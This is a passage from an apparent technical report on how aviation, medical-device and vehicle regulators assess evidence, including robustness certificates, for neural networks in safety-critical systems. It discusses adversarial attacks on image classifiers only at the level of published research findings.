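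Suppose the company can prove that conversion changes each score by at most 0.001 for every input in a perturbation set. If a certificate shows that the highest score exceeds every other score by more than 0.002 throughout the set, the converted version on the aircraft will also give the certified answer for every input in the set. Comparing the two versions on test images would show only that they agree on those images.

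EASA lists the Winograd method for convolutions among the optimisations that applicants may use at this stage, provided they confirm that it does not affect the model's behaviour beyond the stated tolerances. Jia and Rinard's counterexamples were most common with this method, so a comparison on ordinary images is not enough to show that a certificate still holds after the optimisation.

EASA also wants applicants to repeat the stability and robustness checks on the converted network, under IMP-09 and IMP-10. For IMP-10 it anticipates bad weather and inputs from outside the ODD, but does not mention adversarial cases. A company could therefore attack the trained model but not the version that flies, unless it lists adversarial robustness among the properties for IMP-06. It would be safer to attack both. The hardware can also cause difficulties, since EASA says existing guidance does not account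 for graphics processors, whose timing and internal interference are hard to predict.

### EASA's proposed rules and the industry standard

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes it as a response to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, which do not apply directly to aircraft. The specifications are soft law, so an applicant should be able to propose another way to meet the underlying rules.

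The public could comment on the proposal until March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said this second proposal was due in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. Until it does, the general framework is not linked to the existing aviation regulations, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

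EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also explores Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. These additions do not make it easier to produce evidence for a simple camera network.

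Most applicants lack a shared industry standard comparable to DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE, an American one, has been working on such a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that the committee planned to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page lists the supporting information and worked use cases for mid-2027.

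The first edition will stop at DAL C and cover only networks trained on labelled data and then frozen. SAE International and EUROCAE also exclude information security, so a company that follows the edition will still need a separate argument about deliberate attacks. The committee is preparing another report on that subject.

EASA sets the same limit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning part contains no DAL A or B items. Under this policy, a network could not be used in a DAL A function even if it had outstanding robustness certificates.

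### The FAA's incremental approach

The FAA and each applicant agree on the evidence for a project through an *issue paper*, which records how the project will deal with a new problem. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA rejects, for now, a single guideline that prescribes one type of evidence for all AI. It wants to begin with less critical functions and move to more critical ones as it gains experience. It separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which it treats as a research topic.

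The best-documented example is the Recommended Cruise Level function from the avionics company Collins Aerospace. It advises the pilot on the best altitude, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that takes much more computation. Collins chose a DAL D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. Collins submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, recorded in an approved issue paper. Cofer, a co-author, works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.

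The agreement is evidence of what the FAA will accept, but its implications are narrow because the network imitates an existing algorithm, so Collins can generate as many correct answers as it needs. The company with the traffic camera has no algorithm to compare its network with, so it has to collect and label images. EASA similarly prefers real test data, but accepts that when a network replaces a high-fidelity model, the data may come entirely from that model.

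The FAA's plans for general guidance are less advanced. In its roadmap, the FAA set early 2026 as the date for position papers on specific uses, but gave no date for advisory circulars, which would describe methods any applicant could use. It estimated in July 2024 that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

Research reports from 2026 do not suggest that this will happen much sooner. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates current verification and validation methods and run-time safeguards. It finds that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification, and recommends new AI-specific standards. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so its findings may understate what verifiers can do now. However, the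 report focuses mainly on managing model uncertainty, and faster verifiers would solve only part of that problem.

### How the two authorities differ

EASA starts from general objectives and the FAA from particular projects, but the larger difference for a developer may be what they examine. EASA's guidance follows the development process from data collection to the final program. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises this process over evaluating the deployed model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics of a trained model that the FAA has described in meetings with industry. The right-hand column below gives the closest EASA objectives, though the match is approximate.

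| FAA characteristic | What it measures | Closest EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | LM-09 (performance on the test set) |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD, and unintended outputs outside it | LM-10 (requirements-based verification), LM-13 |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | LM-04, LM-14 |
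| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input does | LM-12, IMP-09 |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | DM-08 (coverage of the ODD) |

Of the FAA's six characteristics, none of which mentions attackers, robustness certificates fit best under sensitivity. A verifier can bound the change in output over a whole perturbation set, and for a Lipschitz network the constant $K$ is a bound on sensitivity. The FAA expects applicants to turn each characteristic into requirements for their own system and then show that the deployed system meets them. An applicant using a certificate would therefore need to state the reason for its radius.

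Seeking approval from both authorities could mean doing much of this work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated certification could make machine learning uneconomic to use, and they want both authorities to adopt ED-324. All three work for manufacturers that would save money if that happened, but their concern is reasonable. A company can limit the duplication by keeping one set of evidence, measured on the converted network, and organizing it differently for each authority.

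### Formal proofs for ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is the best case for formal proof in aviation. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

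Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex verifier on these networks in 2017. One property required that the network never select "clear of conflict" in a range of situations where an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours of total computing time. A harder property applied to all 45 networks, and Reluplex proved it for 41 and ran out of time on the other four. It found counterexamples to a third property in 35 of 36 networks.

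EASA's remark about local evaluations does not apply to this type of network, because these proofs cover whole ranges of distance, speed and angle. Engineers can also read the properties as requirements, which DO-333 calls for. The counterexamples are useful too, because each one is a specific encounter that an engineer can examine.

The proofs concern one piece of advice at one moment. They do not show that a drone following the advice for a minute avoids the intruder, because that also depends on how both aircraft move and on errors in the measured positions. The proofs also did not lead to approval of the networks. The standardised ACAS Xu still uses tables, and the networks remain a research benchmark.

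### Runway signs and runway alignment

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues have applied existing standards to a network that detects and classifies airport signs. They first argued that the system could comply at DAL D, where DO-178C doesn't require the two most difficult items, low-level requirements and code coverage. In *Runway Sign Classifier: A DAL C Certifiable Machine Learning System* (2023), they targeted the stricter DAL C, using two redundant networks of dissimilar design.

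ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, lets two independent parts that each meet DAL D share a DAL C function. The applicant would then have to meet 26 software objectives for each network instead of 62. This argument depends on the networks failing independently, but two networks that learned from similar images may both fail when the sun is low, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together.

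EASA would probably object for another reason. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system. The classifier is a worked example by researchers, and "certifiable" in the paper's title means that they see a path to approval, not that an authority has granted it.

A more ambitious study skips the intermediate levels. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds an argument for an AI-assisted system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. It replaces the usual list of objectives with *Overarching Properties*, three general claims that an applicant has to support with evidence:

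- *Intent*: the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs.
- *Correctness*: the system behaves as specified in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the system beyond the specified behaviour causes no unacceptable harm.

This avoids the problem of code coverage, because the applicant does not have to measure coverage if other evidence supports the claims. Robustness certificates and tests could both support correctness. Innocuity is much harder to show, and the FAA calls it the largest challenge for AI. A trained network may respond to patterns that nobody specified, and the applicant has to show that none of these responses is dangerous.

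The study sets out requirements for risks from networks that behave unpredictably and discusses what evidence each premise of the argument needs. According to the study, the approach needs further work on robustness and practicality. Even with a different form of argument, the evidence for a target of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour is still missing.

### AI traffic detection

Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed a real counterpart to the traffic camera, a neural-network system that detects other aircraft visually. The company used it as the main example in a joint project with EASA in 2020 and 2021, which Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. They examined how to carry performance guarantees over from the development computers to the aircraft, how to detect unfamiliar images, and how a tracking program should combine the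 network's successive outputs. They also analysed the hazards of the complete system.

Daedalean had partnered with the avionics manufacturers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring such a product to market. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals of machine-learning systems by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities mentions no such approvals, but it mainly lists guidance and research, so it could have omitted one (EASA, 2026). Developers can use the joint report's methods but cannot cite it as a precedent, because its disclaimer rules out any expectation of future certification.

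## What evidence do medical device regulators accept?

Aviation authorities set the permitted probability of a failure according to its severity. Medical regulators mainly ask whether a device does patients more good than harm, so they accept error rates that would not be allowed in flight controls.

### Benefit weighed against risk

Suppose the lung-scan company from the section on the EU AI Act tests its network on 300 scans that each contain a tumour, and the network finds 270 of the tumours. It misses one in ten, but radiologists miss tumours too. If they find 80% without the software and 88% with it, patients are probably better off with it, provided it does not cause too many unnecessary biopsies.

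In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices by three main routes. Most reviewed devices use the *510(k)* route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. *De Novo* classification is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, for which the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective.

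A device with AI can have a predicate without AI. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that the two must have the same intended use and that the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. An older program with hand-written rules is unlikely to come with a robustness score, so the lung-scan company may have no score to match.

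The FDA can set binding conditions, called *special controls*, for a whole type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists final orders for two types of analysis software, one of which analyses pictures from swallowed camera capsules. The controls for the capsule software address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA could also use special controls to require a robustness test with a fixed perturbation set for every device of a given type.

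### ISO 14971 and IEC 62304

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates their risks, compares these with its own criteria and reduces those that are too high. It should try a safer design first, then protective measures such as a second reader, and only then warnings. If a risk remains too high and further reduction is impractical, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefit outweighs it.

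The lung-scan company might estimate that its network misses a tumour in 1 scan in 500, that the radiologist overlooks the same tumour in a fifth of those cases, and that the delay harms half of the patients affected. Missed tumours would then harm a patient in 1 scan in 5,000. If a new scanner triples the network's misses, the estimate triples too. For a hazard whose probability nobody can estimate, such as an attack, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and bases its decisions on those.

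IEC 62304, the standard for medical software development, classifies software by the harm it could contribute to. To assign a class, the manufacturer assumes that the software is certain to fail and considers whether safeguards outside the software would prevent the harm. The table follows the version amended in 2015.

| Class | Worst outcome after outside safeguards | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
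| A | No unacceptable risk | Requirements, system tests, control of changes |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Also a software architecture, checks of each unit and integration tests |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design for each unit |

A missed tumour can kill, so the detector would be in Class C unless the company can show that the radiologist's own reading is a reliable safeguard. As with aviation's software levels, the class determines how carefully the company must work, but not how accurate or robust the network must be.

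### What the FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

The FDA's most specific guidance on what to submit for AI-enabled devices is still a draft, published on 7 January 2025 and marked "Not for implementation". FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it has moved to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, so manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

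FDA gives much more attention to representative clinical data than to worst-case disturbances. Test images should generally come from hospitals that supplied no development data, and developers should not have access to the images. Using at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. The manufacturer should also report results by subgroup, such as patient age and scanner brand.

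The study plan should state in advance what counts as success, and the comparison of the result with that goal should allow for sampling error. If the lung-scan company's software finds 270 of 300 tumours (90%), the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 86% to 93%, so it would meet a goal of 85% but not 88%. For software that assists a doctor, the main evidence is usually a *reader study*, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software.

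Where the risk justifies it, the FDA asks for an assessment of robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". An appendix to the draft mentions shifted or rotated images, changes in light intensity and random noise as disturbances that may affect an image classifier, especially one that uses a phone camera. This list is the closest the draft comes to a perturbation set, but it gives no maximum angle, brightness change or noise level. The FDA doesn't ask for a robustness certificate in either the validation section or the cybersecurity section. The lung-scan company could offer one as part of its robustness assessment, but would have to justify its own choice of perturbation set.

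The FDA also warns about quality filters that reject difficult images. Suppose one skin-cancer app rejects 200 of 1,000 photos and classifies 760 of the other 800 correctly, while a rival rejects 20 and classifies 882 of the other 980 correctly. On the photos they accept, the first app is 95% accurate and the rival 90%. But if every rejected photo counts as an error, as the FDA suggests for a worst-case check, the first app scores 76% and the rival 88.2%. The same check would be useful for certified accuracy, which a developer could raise by rejecting images that are hard to certify.

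### Model evasion and section 524B

In the same draft, the FDA lists *model evasion*, its term for attacks with adversarial inputs, among the risks that a cyberattack can create. It suggests adversarial training and strict input checks as possible defences, and it wants manufacturers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

The minimum tests it names are fuzz testing and penetration testing, and neither fits this threat well. Fuzz testing sends malformed data, such as a corrupted scan file, to see whether the program crashes, but an adversarial scan is a valid file. Penetration testers try to break into the system, so they may discover that an attacker could alter scans, but not how small an alteration would hide a tumour. A device could pass both tests with an empirical robust accuracy of zero. The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain why their tests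 suit the model's risks, so a reviewer could still ask for adversarial attacks on the neural network.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets the legal duties for makers of "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates and list the device's software components. Section 524B does not mention perturbation sets or certificates. The FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance recommends a secure development framework but, according to the security company Blue Goat Cyber, permits other suitable approaches.

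Reviewers may ask for more than the law's wording suggests. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in AI-specific security questions, even about products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm links this increase to the draft guidance and to AAMI CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised report on the security of machine-learning devices. Its examples concern data management, poisoned training data and access to personal data, not altered images.

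### EU device law

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A notified body must therefore assess it. The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and must support its claims with clinical evidence. The software must also perform repeatably and reliably, be developed according to the state of the art, and be protected against unauthorised access. The MDR does not set a required certified accuracy or define a perturbation set.

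The AI Act adds Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity requirements, due to apply to devices from August 2028. The main guidance on combining the two laws is *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers that the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed in June 2025. According to OpenRegulatory's summary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), high-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's MDR class, and manufacturers may use their existing quality system and technical documentation for both laws if they meet all the requirements of each.

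MDCG states that the views in the document are not legally binding, so the document cannot add a duty to certify robustness that neither law contains. It also predates the Omnibus, so manufacturers should take their deadlines from the amended Act. The trade magazine COMPAMED notes that the AI Act does not explicitly refer to clinical evaluation. The lung-scan company will therefore need a clinical argument for the MDR and a technical one for Article 15, though it may be able to use some of the same test results in both.

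### Performance loss between hospitals and scanners

Regulators have good reason to insist on data from several hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from a third. They measured the *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. The network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems, but 0.815 on images from the third.

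Part of the reason was that about 34% of the X-rays from one training hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A rule that ignored the lungs and scored every image from the first system above every image from the second would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Networks could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, so they could use this shortcut, which did not help at the third system.

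A new type of scanner can reduce accuracy even more. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional eye scans and recommends how urgently a patient needs treatment. It made the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of patients scanned on the original type of scanner and 46.6% of those scanned on another type. The system used one network to map the tissues in the scan and another to make the recommendation. After the researchers retrained only the first network on scans from the new type of scanner, the error rate for that type fell to 3.4%.

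A certificate that covers only small pixel changes to the original scans would not have revealed either failure, because images from another hospital or machine usually differ by far more than that. Clinical validation at other sites can detect such failures before approval, but it cannot cover a scanner that a hospital buys two years later. Monitoring after release is therefore important. FDA encourages it but generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless the special controls for that device type include one.

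### Attacks and certificates on medical images

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case that attackers matter too, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. In their example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a benign mole with high confidence. After they added noise too faint to see, the network was just as confident that the mole was malignant. In an earlier preprint, Finlayson and others had attacked networks that read eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. With access to the weights, they reduced the accuracy of all three to zero.

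These results concern undefended research networks, not approved products, but Finlayson and colleagues describe a plausible motive for attacks. American healthcare providers have a history of exaggerating diagnoses to get higher payments. If an insurer used a network to decide whether to pay for surgery, a dishonest clinic could alter its images until the network's output supported payment. Unlike someone trying to fool a car's camera, the clinic could edit the image file directly.

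*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses randomized smoothing to certify networks that outline organs or lesions in chest X-rays, skin photographs and colonoscopy images. A diffusion model removed the added noise before the network drew its outline, and certified overlap with the correct outlines stayed high even with strong noise. Smoothed segmentation normally abstains on pixels where the network's predictions across noisy copies of the image are closely split, and these pixels tend to lie along the edges of an object. The missing edges may matter little for locating a lung, but a surgeon needs them to see where a tumour ends.

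Low contrast in medical images also limits the size of the pixel changes that a useful certificate can cover. Suppose a faint liver lesion differs from healthy tissue by 15 Hounsfield units, the density scale of CT scans, and the software maps a range of 400 units onto 256 brightness steps. The lesion then stands out by about 10 steps. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 5 steps could darken the lesion, brighten its surroundings and remove the contrast completely. A certificate for "lesion" covering changes of that size would require the network to report a lesion in an image that no longer shows one. The certified limit must therefore be well below 5 steps, but ordinary scanner noise may exceed it.

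A single figure for certified accuracy can also mislead when disease is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans contain a tumour, and the network gives correct, certified answers for 895 healthy scans and 5 tumour scans. Its certified accuracy is 90%, but it gives correct, certified answers for only 10% of the tumour scans. Regulators already expect separate rates for patients with and without a disease, and the company should split its certified accuracy in the same way. Both rates matter because an attacker might try to hide a tumour or make a healthy scan appear to show one.

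### Is clinical validation enough?

One view is that distribution shift is the main hazard and that clinical validation addresses it directly. The pneumonia and eye-scan studies support this view, since large losses occurred without any attacker. An FDA discussion paper on generative AI, published in August, also points towards clinical testing (FDA, 2026). It proposes benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical use, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper describes testing every conceivable input as impractical. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The FDA paper is not guidance, and it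 concerns devices with far more open-ended inputs than a lung-scan classifier.

Clinical validation does not test for fraud or tampering, because the patients in a study are not trying to deceive the network, but a certificate is not necessarily the best protection against them. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) used a generative network to insert tumours into lung scans and remove real ones. The altered scans fooled both radiologists and a detection network. The changes were much too large for a certificate for small perturbations to cover, and a network that reported a realistic fake tumour was reading the image correctly. A digital signature that the scanner adds to each image would reveal such changes, as well as the small ones that a certificate covers.

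Signatures are less useful if the person taking the picture is the attacker. A clinic could photograph a mole at different angles and in different light until the network called it malignant, then submit that unaltered photograph with a valid signature. Here the company needs worst-case evidence for rotation and lighting, from attacks or from certificates for those specific changes. Robustness evidence would not prevent a clinic from submitting a picture of another patient's mole.

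The accuracy cost of certified training makes the choice partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an ordinary network finds 90% of tumours in unaltered scans and none in attacked ones, while a network with certified training finds 88% and 60%. If attackers alter a share $q$ of the tumour scans, the second network finds more tumours overall only if

$$0.88(1-q) + 0.60q > 0.90(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must exceed about 3.2%, or one tumour scan in 31. Within a hospital that protects its images, that is hard to believe. For claims sent to an insurer's automatic system, a similar calculation with false positives could favour the more robust network, because many of the people submitting images would profit from a particular answer.

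The evidence therefore favours requiring clinical validation at independent sites for every device, and adding attack tests where someone has both a motive and a way to alter or select the images. Certificates seem most worthwhile when the network's output takes effect without a doctor looking at the image.

### Retraining and change control plans

The remedy for distribution shift is often to retrain the network, which invalidates its certificates. A toy classifier with two inputs shows why. It reports a tumour when its score is positive, and its score before retraining is

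$$s_{\text{old}} = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 3.$$

For a scan with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, the score is 2. The Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $2/5 = 0.4$. Suppose retraining produces

$$s_{\text{new}} = 6x_1 + 8x_2 - 8.$$

The score for this scan is still 2, and a test on unaltered scans would show no difference. But the Lipschitz constant is 10, so the radius has halved to 0.2. If a disturbance moves the scan by 0.3, to $x_1 = 0.42$ and $x_2 = 0.56$, the old score is 0.5 and the new one is −1, so the retrained classifier misses the tumour where the old certificate guaranteed detection.

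In the United States, a manufacturer can get approval for such updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices on 4 December 2024, and National Law Review dates the current version to 18 August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

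Robustness criteria would fit naturally in the plan, although the FDA's three-part structure does not specifically require certificates. The lung-scan company could specify the perturbation set, the verifier, the time limit and the lowest acceptable certified rates for scans with and without tumours, then rerun the verifier on the new weights after each retraining. If the plan checked only ordinary accuracy, the company could follow it exactly and still release a much less robust network, because even changing the training seed can alter certified robustness while accuracy stays almost constant.

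The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment do not count as a substantial modification. This wording applies less clearly to periodic retraining of an otherwise fixed network, so the provider should agree with its notified body beforehand which updates need a new assessment. The MDR's rules on significant changes also apply.

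## What evidence do vehicle regulators accept?

In the European Union, an authority must approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. Under both systems, carmakers base much of their safety evidence on voluntary engineering standards. Separate standards cover hardware failures, perception errors and AI.

### ISO 26262 and safety integrity levels

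ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Under the 2018 edition, engineers give each hazard three ratings:

- *Severity* runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- *Exposure* runs from E1, for very unlikely situations, to E4, for those that take up more than 10% of driving time.
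- *Controllability* runs from C1, if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, if fewer than 90% could.

The ratings determine the hazard's *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL). ISO 26262 provides a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

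Suppose the carmaker's network could mistake a red light for green and send the car into a busy junction. The crash could kill someone (S3), and the carmaker rates the situation as common in city driving (E4). If a driver supervises the car and at least 90% of drivers would brake in time (C2), the total is 9, or ASIL C. In a driverless car nobody can brake (C3), so the same network needs ASIL D. The carmaker would have to justify the C2 rating, since people who supervise an automated system tend to stop paying attention. The carmaker may also be able to split an ASIL between redundant parts, which the next section discusses.

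| ASIL | Target for random hardware failures that could cause the hazard, per hour | Formal verification of software units |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | No recommendation |
| B | Below $10^{-7}$ (recommended) | No recommendation |
| C | Below $10^{-7}$ | Recommended |
| D | Below $10^{-8}$ | Recommended |

The figure of $10^{-8}$ per hour covers random hardware failures, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the memory that holds the weights. Engineers can estimate how often these happen from the failure rates of components. When a network misreads a traffic light in low sun, all the hardware may be working correctly, so the mistake doesn't count towards the target. For design mistakes, ISO 26262 relies on careful development, as aviation standards do. Its formal verification, like that in DO-333, concerns the code and not whether the trained network recognises red lights.

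### ISO 21448 and misperception

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, a subject known as the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). For example, a camera may have too little contrast, a network may not have learned to recognise a rare kind of traffic light, or a driver may misuse the system in a foreseeable way. A *triggering condition*, such as low sun behind a traffic light, turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour.

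The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them. For known hazardous scenarios, the carmaker can improve the network, add a sensor or restrict the operational design domain (ODD), and test the result. It also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk meets a criterion it has set and justified.

The field tests fit this process best of the carmaker's three kinds of evidence, because driving through rain and dusk can reveal triggering conditions that nobody had listed. But 40,000 km is far too little to show a low rate of fatal accidents, as the earlier mileage calculation showed. The 620 certificates contribute less, because each covers tiny changes to a scene the carmaker has already recorded. A proof over a range of fog densities would be more useful, since fog is a plausible triggering condition.

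ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), does not cover deliberate attacks. It applies when dirt or random graffiti hides part of a stop sign, but if an attacker paints the same pattern, carmakers treat it as a cybersecurity matter under ISO/SAE 21434. The network receives the same image in both cases, so the SOTIF and cybersecurity teams should share their test results.

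### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of both safety standards to machine learning. The carmaker starts with a safety requirement for the vehicle and refines it until it applies to the model. For example, "do not enter a junction on red" could become a requirement to recognise a red light at least 60 m before the stop line. Engineers could then derive a limit on how often the model may report a red light as green over several successive images.

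The carmaker also has to define the model's input space, identify safety-related properties such as robustness, and analyse what could cause errors. The carmaker then supports an assurance argument with evidence from data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a perturbation set or a minimum certified accuracy, so the carmaker would have to derive both from its own requirements.

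Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, write that ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They describe a workflow based on these documents:

1. A safety engineer states a requirement after analysing the risks.
2. A control engineer turns it into limits on measurable quantities.
3. A formal-methods expert writes those limits as a property that a verifier can check.

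This works fairly well for industrial controllers like those at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, because a requirement such as "the temperature must never exceed 60°C" is already almost a formula. "The car must recognise every red light" is harder to write as one, so a carmaker can complete the last step only for narrower properties, such as the system giving the same answer when the image changes slightly.

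ISO/PAS 8800 is provisional. A publicly available specification (PAS) normally lasts three years, and ISO can extend that once, to six years. ISO must therefore convert ISO/PAS 8800 into another kind of document or withdraw it by the end of 2030.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products that do not rely on a human driver. It requires a safety case but lets the manufacturer choose the methods and passing scores. Its long lists of topics and common pitfalls help an independent assessor find gaps in the argument. An assessor could accept the carmaker's certificates as evidence, but would probably ask which real disturbance changes each pixel by at most 2 brightness steps.

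The standard also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true. Suppose the carmaker claims that its network misreads fewer than one red light per million approaches. If data from the road show three per million, the claim is false and the safety case needs revision, even if nobody has been hurt.

### UN type approval

Under *type approval*, an authority examines a vehicle design and then permits the sale of vehicles that match it. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals.

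UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in certain traffic but can prompt the driver to take over. It entered into force in January 2021, and Highways News described it as the first binding international regulation for this level of automation. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and development process, has the car tested on a track in situations such as another vehicle cutting in, and checks it in real traffic. The authority therefore gets its robustness evidence mainly from the audit file, along with a small number of physical tests. The regulation does not require robustness certificates or adversarial attacks on the network.

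A new UN regulation, number 185, covers systems that perform the whole driving task. The UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

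The main requirement is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The manufacturer must also show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible, so a carmaker that relies on simulated fog would have to check it against real fog.

The new text contains few fixed tests. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the draft relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to UN session reports reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers could also use different approaches to determine and apply the safety level for the comparison with a human driver, and would explain how they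 do so.

This flexibility lets a carmaker submit certificates, attack results or both, but the approval authority must be able to judge what it receives. A UN proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* warned that approval authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), WP.29's agenda for its November 2026 session includes guidance on evidence and the structure of safety cases.

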